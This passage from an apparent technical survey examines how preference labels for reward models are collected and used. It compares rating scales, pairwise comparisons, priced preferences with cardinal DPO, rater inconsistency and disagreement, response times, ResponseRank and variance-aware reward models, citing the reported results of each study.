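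*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) found roughly this pattern among 3,434 Taiwanese students who answered questions about their career interests. Different groups used different response formats, from five points to a slider. Reliability here means how precisely the answers distinguish one student from another. The table shows the least and most reliable of the six types of interest.

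| Format | "Realistic" interests | "Conventional" interests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.626 | 0.803 |
| 7 points | 0.729 | 0.853 |
| 9 points | 0.765 | 0.870 |
| 20 points | 0.800 | 0.860 |
| 101 points | 0.835 | 0.887 |
| Slider | 0.841 | 0.902 |

Across all six types, the gains slowed after about seven or eight options. A simulation by the same researchers suggests that fine scales matter more when there are fewer questions. Moving from three options to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.856 with 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 with 61.

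Response styles may inflate these figures. A student who always marks the far end of the line is consistent, and so looks reliable. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites a study in which response styles accounted for a larger share of the variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, researchers corrected for differences in how people used a well-being questionnaire. Reliability fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.64 and 0.67 for the four-point version and between 0.72 and 0.82 for the 11-point version. Much of the original consistency therefore seems to have come from response styles, but the 11-point version remained more reliable than the four-point one.

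These questionnaires measure the people answering them, whereas a preference dataset measures the responses being rated. When one student gives higher answers than another throughout a career test, that is information about the student, but a developer has to treat the same habit in a rater as error. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how quickly the benefits of extra options fade than of how reliable raters' grades are.

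Unlimited scales have done less well. In three experiments, linguists compared binary and seven-point judgments of sentences with magnitude estimation, in which raters choose their own numbers. All three methods were about equally informative, but magnitude estimation sometimes added spurious variation. Overall, there is a good case for moving from two options to about seven, and a much weaker one for using magnitude estimation.

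### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the response with the higher rating also wins a direct comparison. People scored individual responses from Alpaca-7B, an early and fairly weak chat model, from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of them with "equal" as an option. The paper reported that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

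| Result | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer from both methods | 40.6% |
| A tie with one method but not the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements between ratings and comparisons involved a tie. Ratings produced more ties (40.8% against 30.9%), partly because about 80% of responses scored above 4, where only three whole-number scores were available. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time.

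Differences between people can explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one rater's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons was 63.1%. Changing the question therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater, so the 60% figure isn't good evidence that the question itself distorts people's preferences.

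In some cases, raters' judgments may still depend on whether they compare responses or score each one alone. For example, raters preferred a dense response to a dull one when they compared the two, but took points off the dense response for its density when they scored it alone. The choice of question also affected the evaluation of trained models. The researchers trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5 this time, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The advantage of comparison training disappeared, but a difference of 0.7 points is weak evidence that rating training was better.

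*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that newer AI judges still often gave scores that conflicted with their own pairwise choices, particularly on hard questions. Qualified human raters were also inconsistent on complex, high-quality responses, and sometimes preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A.

### Putting a price on a better answer

Research on juries suggests that people may struggle to express the strength of a judgment in dollars. Prices could in principle provide what ratings lack, because $5 is five times $1 whatever the prompt is about. But when people eligible for jury duty judged personal injury cases in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), their dollar awards were erratic, even though they largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be. *Assessing Punitive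 Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade) reports that judgments on a scale from 0 to 6 were fairly uniform across race, age, education, wealth and gender, but became unpredictable once people had to turn them into dollars.

Some of this variation may be harmless. If one juror always names ten times as much money as another, dividing each juror's awards by that juror's typical award makes them comparable. This doesn't help if a juror's idea of a large award changes from case to case.

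Dollar answers also may not measure value at all. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that when people state prices for public goods, they mainly express how they feel about the issue. The amounts correlate strongly with other measures of liking, but change too little with the quantity of the good. A rater who answers this way might offer about the same to correct one dangerous dose as to correct ten. Adding up such amounts would give the wrong answer about which model is better.

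In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum had five raters, some undergraduates and others experienced freelancers, put prices on the differences between AI responses in more than 25,000 pairs from Arena and Anthropic's data. For each pair, the raters put the better response on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. They said this took about 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. In one example, a rater would pay 6.34 to get a full explanation of data structures instead of an error message. In another, a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

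Whitfill and Slocum's released data mixes prices with values from a form of magnitude estimation, in which a reference improvement is worth 1 and raters value other improvements in proportion to it. The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum argue that real and hypothetical payments usually give similar results. Exaggerating every value by the same factor would do no harm, since only the ratios matter, but raters may exaggerate more for some kinds of improvement than for others. A rater who doesn't need the medical advice might also sincerely be willing to pay nothing to have it corrected, although the developer would pay a great deal.

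Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's valuations by their standard deviation, which removes real differences in how much people care. It can also distort comparisons between prompts, because each pair in the training data had only one rater. If one rater received more medical questions than another, that rater's valuations should vary more, and the division would wrongly shrink them. On a small separate set, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. They could earn bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

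### Did the prices produce better models?

To train on the valuations, Whitfill and Slocum used a version of DPO that they call cardinal DPO, with the loss

(Δ − w)²

where w is the price and Δ is DPO's reward difference. Like the ratings term in ML-RDPO, this loss pulls Δ toward a stated number, and squaring the error gives unusually large prices a lot of influence.

The first experiment compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a rater could judge which model was better overall. For each prompt, raters also chose between the two responses and put a value on the difference. Each training method then adjusted a single number that set how much weight each model got. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the rater preferred, or if the rater was indifferent between them.

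Cardinal DPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the published percentages imply that the rater preferred cardinal DPO's choice in 32 of them, preferred ordinary DPO's in 4 and was indifferent in 12. This is the best evidence that the prices contain information that choices lack. However, a rater who had already priced three differences could compare the models by adding up the amounts, which would favor cardinal DPO. Whitfill and Slocum also chose this design after it looked more promising than others in a pilot, so the gap may be smaller in a new sample.

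Another experiment trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the real choices and prices:

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
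| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO lost accuracy on style and gained a little on more important differences, as one would hope if raters put higher prices on errors of substance. But neither method predicted the held-out choices much better than a coin flip would. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the difference was about ten wins.

The results also changed greatly with β, the setting that controls drift from the starting model. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO predicted 65.0% of choices and ordinary DPO predicted 50.0%. At 0.25, both predicted 34.0%, well below chance. With choices weighted by price, cardinal DPO did better at all three values of β, but the size of any advantage is uncertain because the results varied so much. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

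Whitfill and Slocum also report that cardinal DPO's reward differences predicted held-out prices with a 56% smaller squared error than ordinary DPO's. This comparison strongly favors cardinal DPO, because it was trained to minimize that error on prices from the same raters, while ordinary DPO was not trained on prices. A fairer test would first rescale ordinary DPO's scores to fit the prices as well as possible. They also argue that the distribution of prices contradicts the Bradley-Terry model because it isn't logistic, but the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in choices about one pair, not for how strengths vary from pair to pair.

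In a separate simulation, the labels came from a reward model's scores for pairs of responses instead of human valuations. The researchers gave cardinal DPO the exact score differences and ordinary DPO only the winners. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so the experiment shows how much accurate numbers would help if raters could provide them.

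### Answers without a settled preference

All these methods assume that a preference exists before the question is asked. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. He called such answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the judgments used to train AI models are also non-attitudes, and that people construct others on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists have known since the 1970s, for example, that people may choose one option over another but put a higher number on the second.

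The same rater can give very different scores to the same or very similar material. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one rater gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

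Such extremes were unusual. When two PluriHarms prompts had the same meaning, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 PRISM cases in which a rater's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be preferences raters had constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, and the categories depend partly on the researchers' view of which topics people could have real preferences about.

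Inconsistency also affected the overall result. PluriHarms raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise doesn't average out, because it makes the results more lenient.

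There are other possible explanations. A rater who scores almost everything above 90 can rarely give two prompts scores 15 points apart, and so will look consistent. Removing raters at random would also change some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%. Even if it does, the majority vote of the remaining raters isn't necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

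They also consider whether a better model of noise would be enough. They agree that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference. But they object that the order of the responses or the wording of the question could produce the same 75%, and a reward model shouldn't learn those effects. Carelessness is another possible cause, but raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between raters.

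The PRISM and PluriHarms results come from scores on a 100-point scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse responses often reflect stable preferences. The evidence therefore counts more against asking for precise numbers than against asking for choices. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of questions in each project, which would show a developer how much of the detail in raters' answers stays the same when they are asked again.

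## Is a rater's doubt the same as disagreement between raters?

Raters can split evenly because they are unsure or because they hold firm but opposite preferences. The two cases need different remedies, since closer reading may resolve doubt but more thought will not resolve a difference in taste.

### Two ways to split a vote

Suppose four raters judge two pairs of responses. The first pair is two thank-you notes with almost the same wording. In the second, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and response A is 50 words long while response B is 350.

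| Rater | Thank-you notes | Necklace answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A slightly better, unsure | A much better, sure |
| Ben | A slightly better, unsure | A much better, sure |
| Chloe | B slightly better, unsure | B much better, sure |
| Dev | B slightly better, unsure | B much better, sure |
| Binary votes | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Soft label | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The soft-label loss pulls the two scores together for both pairs. That is right for the thank-you notes, where either response will do. For the necklace question, equal scores mean the language model may give either answer, and each would annoy half the users. The model might do better to ask how much detail the user wants, but a developer can't tell from a label of 0.5 that this is worth teaching.

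A majority vote loses even more. If a fifth rater slightly prefers A, both pairs are recorded as "A chosen", just as they would be if all five raters strongly preferred A. Averaging the grades doesn't help either, because two grades of +1 and two of −1 average zero, and so do two of +3 and two of −3. Nvidia's merging rule would separate the pairs, but only by recording no overall preference for the notes and discarding the necklace answers. A dataset has to store each rater's grade to preserve the difference.

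### Asking the same rater again

Repeated ratings can separate the two cases without asking anyone how they feel. Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i picks A, and p the average of these probabilities. The variance of a vote from a randomly chosen rater then has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The variance of the labels is the sum of two terms, the first measuring how inconsistent individual raters are and the second how much raters differ from each other. If all four raters would pick A half the time, the variance is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. If two always pick A and two never do, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If two pick A 90% of the time and the other two pick it 10% of the time, it is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

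One vote from each rater is enough to measure the total variance in the votes, but not how much comes from raters' own doubt and how much from disagreement between them. Asking each rater the same question again separates the two, because the variance from doubt equals half the rate at which raters change their answers. Unsure raters would change their answers half the time, firm raters would never change them, and the mixed group would change them 18% of the time. Raters who remember their first answer will seem more certain than they are, so the second vote should come days later.

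However, raters can switch for different reasons. Chloe, who found the two answers about interest-rate swaps equally good, and Dev, who couldn't judge them, would probably both switch if forced to choose twice. Asking how confident they are could distinguish them, since Chloe is sure of her judgment and Dev isn't. But this depends on how well people can judge their own confidence and on how confidence is defined on the form. For example, Ana may be sure that she prefers the short necklace answer and equally sure that many people don't.

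In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three raters read 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers also sorted the pairs by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several, and by whether the responses were paraphrases of each other. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the raters' estimates when there was one correct answer and 0.57 when there were several. Whether the responses were paraphrases made almost no difference (0.63 against 0.64), although only 26 pairs were paraphrases. The estimates were also predictions of what other people would prefer rather than counts of actual votes.

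The same researchers then trained a reward model with a margin based on ten votes for each pair, all simulated by one language model. The margin was largest when the votes were unanimous and zero when they split evenly. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But ten samples from one model are more like one rater answering ten times than like ten people, so the margin may partly measure that model's inconsistency.

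### Why close choices take longer

Response time is a third source of evidence, and developers can record it without asking raters another question. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took longer to choose when the bars were equally close to the target. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the running total reaches the threshold for one of them. A strong preference moves the total steadily in one direction. When the options are close, random fluctuations push the total back and forth, so it takes longer to reach a threshold.

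The average speed of this movement is called the drift. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, models of preference usually make it proportional to the difference in utility between the options. If the thresholds are at a and −a, the drift toward A is v, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A chosen) = σ(2av)

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1. When v is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with Δ = 2av. The second contains information that the choice lacks, as the values for a = 1 show.

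| Drift toward A | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | Almost exactly 100% | 0.125 |

When drift rises from 4 to 8, choices hardly change but response time halves. Response times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, where binary labels carry the least information about how strong the preference is.

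Response times are also easy to misread. A cautious rater waits for more evidence, which means a higher threshold. With a = 2, this rater takes 1.93 units on average over a pair with a drift of 1, while a hasty rater with a = 1 takes 1.00 over a pair with no difference at all. The recorded time also includes reading, and Kaufmann and colleagues say that fatigue, boredom and pay affect it too. Some people are slow because they are weighing two attractive options that conflict. Response times also don't show whether a typo matters, because raters spot it quickly either way.

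The three measures should give different patterns for different kinds of split:

| Reason for the split | Confidence in the choice | Second answer | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are nearly equal | Low | Often changes | Long |
| Raters don't know the subject | Low | Often changes | Long, or short if they guess |
| Raters have firm but opposite tastes | High | Usually the same | Short |

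Fast, repeatable answers that still differ from person to person are the best sign of real disagreement.

### What raters disagree about

Few preference datasets contain such measurements, so researchers mostly have to infer the cause of a split from the responses. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose individual ratings they released. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This definition excludes splits like the one over the thank-you notes, but 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 still met it.

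The researchers developed a list of ten causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they agreed. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
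| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other printed a server's command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so raters could not determine which one is right by being more careful.

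Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not noise. The table is good evidence that the answers in diverging pairs usually differ in matters of taste. It is weaker evidence that taste decided the votes, because the researchers judged the causes by reading the pairs and did not ask the raters to choose again. If a careless rater picks at random between a short and a long answer, the result can still look like a disagreement about length. The three researchers' labels also agreed only moderately, with a kappa just below 0.6 for each dataset.

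### How do reward models score divisive pairs?

If a reward model represented disagreement well, it would score two responses closer together when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref: the one described earlier, which used majority labels, and another that used every rater's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. The last column shows how often a language-model judge chose a winner instead of declaring a tie.

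| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels | Judge declares a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 73.1% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 73.8% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |

Both reward models and the judge treated divisive pairs like clear ones. This is probably because the responses in a divisive pair often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and a single score has to go up or down with length for everyone.

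Training on every label lowered the probabilities for pairs in general, not just for those on which raters diverged. The 66% for diverging pairs isn't necessarily too high, since a three-to-one vote counts as diverging. The model's failure was giving hardly more than that to pairs on which nobody dissented.

The researchers next tried a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It assumes that a rater's judgment of the difference between two responses follows a normal distribution, and that the rater reports a tie if the difference is within 0.5, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference if it is larger. Training fits the predicted shares of these grades to the raters' actual grades. If the mean difference is zero, for instance, 13% of the grades should be "significant" when the standard deviation is 1, and 62% when it is 3. The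 grades can thus distinguish the thank-you notes from the necklace answers, even though the average is zero for both.

The researchers measured how often each method picked out the divisive pair when given one divisive pair and one that raters agreed on. Guessing scores 50%. The Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 45.8% on MultiPref, because this method uses a small score difference as the sign of a divisive pair, and the divisive pairs didn't have small differences. The mean-and-variance model scored 61.5% and was no worse at predicting which response raters preferred. An earlier version that ignored ties and the strength of preferences scored 54.9% and was much worse at predicting choices, so the richer labels probably helped. Still, 61.5% is too low to rely on for any single pair.

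When disagreement between raters goes unrecorded, automatic judges can penalize models for responses that some raters would prefer. Zhang and colleagues used another of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark for chat models. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favored complying. For six others, a model asked what the user meant, and the judge preferred a different response in five of those cases.

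### Training on the order of strengths

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues proposed, can use response times, stated grades or agreement between raters as a sign of strength. It doesn't assume that a two-second answer shows twice the preference of a four-second one, only that the faster answer probably shows a stronger preference if the same rater gave both. It works in four steps:

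1. Put comparisons into groups within which the signal means roughly the same thing, such as all those by one rater.
2. Order the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model so that its reward differences reproduce the order.

The fourth step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. For two comparisons with reward differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, where the first preference is stronger, the probability of the observed order is

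[e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1)] × [e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison. If the differences are 2 and 1, the correct order has a probability of 49% and the reverse order 22%, so training rewards a larger gap for the stronger preference. The imaginary comparison ensures that both differences become positive. With only one real comparison in the group, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), which is ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

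Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different training data, so their averages are much more reliable than the results of single runs.

| Source of the order | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random | 47.7% |
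| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

Agreement between raters added 3.0 points. The strength of preference that raters stated added 0.6 points, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Ordering by response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than using no order.

On test pairs from MultiPref itself, a random order raised accuracy from 70.9 to 72.2%, and stopping ordinary training after two passes through the data raised it to 74.2%. Part of ResponseRank's benefit there must therefore come from reducing overfitting rather than from information about strength. Reduced overfitting doesn't explain the benefit on RewardBench 2, where only the informative orders helped.

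### What did agreement add?

The agreement score is the difference between the two sides' totals divided by the number of raters, with each clear preference counting as 1 and each slight one as ½. Four clear votes for A give 1. Three clear votes for A and one for B give ½, and so do four slight votes for A. The score is zero for both the thank-you notes and the necklace answers. Like a soft label, it merges doubt with disagreement, so its success doesn't show that separating the two improves a reward model.

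The methods also used different amounts of data, since ordinary training used one randomly chosen rating for each pair and the agreement score used all four. To check whether the extra ratings alone explained the gain, Kaufmann and colleagues used them as soft labels in the ordinary loss. One version added 0.5 points and another lost 0.4. Neither change was statistically significant, so the ranking method did get more out of the same ratings.

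When ResponseRank used agreement between raters, it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but at four ratings per pair it needed almost three times as many ratings. With only 30% of the pairs, it scored 41.2%, while ordinary training scored 52.6% when trained on the full set, which took fewer ratings in total. Some of this gap is because the smaller set also meant fewer training steps. Even so, the results support using agreement when a developer already has several ratings per pair, but not buying more ratings to measure it.

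### Why did stated strength and response time add so little?

Kaufmann and colleagues give two reasons for the weak result from stated strength. The method can rank a slight preference only against a clear one from the same rater, which left a third of the comparisons without a partner, and a single rater's grade is noisy. Noise is probably the more important reason, because missing partners and short rankings alone are unlikely to explain why stated strength helped so little. When the researchers removed part of the agreement information, the gain on RewardBench 2 didn't disappear until about three quarters of that information was missing. Rankings of just two comparisons also did better than ordinary training when agreement determined their order.

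MultiPref's response times are a poor measure of preference strength because they also cover the rest of the form, including the separate grades and written justifications. Within a typical rater's answers, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with agreement among raters. The correlation with agreement was partly due to text length, since it weakened to −0.05 when only texts of similar length were compared.

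A simulation suggests that ResponseRank can benefit from more informative response times. The simulation generated choices and times from a drift-diffusion model and gave each group of comparisons its own speed, as if different raters had answered. ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices, compared with 76.3% for ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 69.9% when all the times were ranked together, ignoring these differences in speed. The small gain came under favorable conditions, because the simulated times depended on preference strength. Response times might be worth another try on forms that record only a choice between two options.

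### Do strong grades predict another rater's choice?

Agreement between raters was useful but expensive to measure, so it would help if one rater's strong grade predicted what other raters would choose. The audit of HelpSteer3 by Khorasani and colleagues, described earlier, set aside one rater's answer and compared it with the others'. That rater agreed with the others more often when their average grade was strong. The agreement rate was 3.65 percentage points higher in the group with the strongest average grades than in the group with the weakest (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). In a larger part of the data, with 57,566 answers, the difference was 4.2 points.

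These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but Nvidia's filter had probably already removed the sharpest conflicts. If each usable pair had three ratings, the published totals imply that all three raters agreed on 2,349 pairs and split two to one on 118. Every failure in the audit came from the lone dissenter on one of those 118 pairs.

The design also leaves out even splits, because it uses an answer only when all the remaining raters agree, and removing one rater from a two-to-two split leaves two against one. The audit therefore can't test whether strong grades predict disagreement on pairs like the necklace answers, where every grade is strong. Khorasani and colleagues add that strong grades could predict agreement either because the gap in quality is large or because the prompt has little noise. A developer could repeat the test on HelpSteer2 without requiring the remaining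 raters to agree, using the ratings that Zhang and colleagues released.

### A mean and a spread for each response

Reward models that predict a variance go back to Thurstone's idea that some items are more ambiguous than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine when such a model can learn anything definite. Let each response have a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability of choosing A is then

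Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ converts standard deviations of a normal curve into a probability. This is Thurstone's law without the correlation between impressions, and it has the same problem as a separate noise scale for each prompt. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten changes no choice rate, and neither does adding the same amount to every mean, so preference pairs fix neither the scale nor the zero point.

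The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the noise, but then it can represent a divided vote only by shrinking the difference between the scores. Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each response on its own. These anchor labels record whether the response is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to sorting responses into bad, middling and good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the shares of judgments above each threshold, converted into standard deviations. Then

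s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is 2 and r is 1. If 98% place another response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0, so s is 1 and r is still 1. Raters comparing the two responses would split evenly, and you couldn't tell from their votes that the first response divides opinion more.

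The calculation requires many people's judgments of each response or of similar ones. But in the experiments, the anchor labels came from scores given by Skywork, an existing reward model, or by DeepSeek language models acting as judges. Two cutoffs turned these scores into labels. A single model's score doesn't directly show how people differ, so the learned variance may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict from the text.

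On three-billion-parameter reward models trained on HelpSteer3, the anchors improved the results:

| Method | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| With anchors from Skywork | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| With anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 61.4% |

As the theory would suggest, predicting a variance without anchors didn't help. With anchors, the means and standard deviations were also less correlated. But none of the competing methods received the anchor labels, which contain a stronger model's assessment of each response. An ordinary reward model might also have improved if it had trained on them. The gains were uneven too. With training on MultiPref, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors raised the RewardBench score from 71.7% to 80.4%, but the PPE-P score fell from 59.3% to 58.2%.

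When Fang and colleagues chose the best of several responses, penalizing those with a large standard deviation s led to better choices, as scored by a separate reward model. This cautious policy would also penalize a response that some people love and others dislike.

Even an accurate variance would not show whether raters are unsure or disagree with each other. Four very unsure raters can produce the same spread of judgments as four who hold firm but different views. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups judgments by the values behind them, using raters' written reasons or their backgrounds, and gives each group its own reward scores and noise scale. This can represent firm disagreement as a difference between groups, as long as the reasons reveal it. The noise scales still can't be compared between groups, just as they can't be compared between prompts.

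### Uncertainty from too little data

A reward model can also be unreliable because it was trained on too few similar examples. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls this epistemic uncertainty and compares ways of measuring it. A common one is to train several reward models from different starting points and measure how much their scores differ. If their scores range from 1.5 to 2.5 for response A and from 0.5 to 1.5 for response B, the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater chooses A lies between 50% and 88%.

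This range describes what the developer doesn't yet know about raters, not what raters doubt or dispute. The models might all predict that raters will split evenly on a familiar question about answer length. They might also give widely different scores to an answer that states a wrong drug dose in a language missing from the training data, although any pharmacist would spot the error. More labels for similar pairs should narrow the range, but they won't change raters' preferences about length.

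In the experiments, the size of the reward model and the model it started from had the most effect on the results, more than the method for estimating uncertainty. The paper recommends starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

Developers use such estimates to decide which pairs to send to raters next, and confusing the kinds of uncertainty can waste money. *RewardUQ* notes that some methods select pairs whose scores are close together. A pair that splits people evenly will always qualify, so the developer could keep paying for votes on it long after the even split is clear. If the developer instead selects pairs that several models score differently, this pair should no longer be selected once the models all predict an even split.

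## When is a binary label enough?

Graded labels, prices, confidence reports and repeated votes all take time that raters could spend on more binary labels. Binary labels are enough when the extra detail wouldn't change what a developer does. Even when it would, binary labels can be the better choice if the same budget buys enough of them.

### When only the order matters

Suppose a chat service generates four answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest reward score. If the best answer scores 2, the user sees the same answer whether the runner-up scores 1.9 or −50. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used for choosing responses only has to put them in the right order. In its simulations with 5,000 to 40,000 binary labels, ordinary classifiers consistently did better than Bradley-Terry models, which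 turn the labels into strengths of preference, except that Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Binary labels can therefore be useful even if they aren't converted into strengths.

Getting the order right also guarantees some improvement in reinforcement learning. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward model ranks responses correctly, the language model that best solves the RLHF problem has a higher average true reward than the starting model. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the starting model gives each of them equally often, for an average of 3.7. A reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 gets the order right but the sizes wrong. With β = 1, training on its scores still raises the average true reward to 6.9. Training on the true rewards would raise it to almost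 10, so the wrong sizes lose about half of the possible gain.

Correct order alone doesn't make training fast, either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce. The paper's lower limit on training time is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of those scores. Suppose one reward model scores two equally likely responses 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have the order right, but the second model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, which makes the limit about 12 times longer. Stretching all the scores would fix this example but wouldn't help a reward model whose scores are well spread on some prompts and bunched together on others. This is only an indirect argument for graded labels,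 since binary labels also produce large score differences where raters agree.

Image generation provides a more direct counterexample. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) trained image models on several candidate images per prompt, each with a reward score. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks made the results worse. Recording only which image won also gave worse results than using the scores, on all five measures. The experiment shows that accurate information about how much better one image is than another helps training, but because the scores were not human grades, it doesn't show that raters can supply that information.

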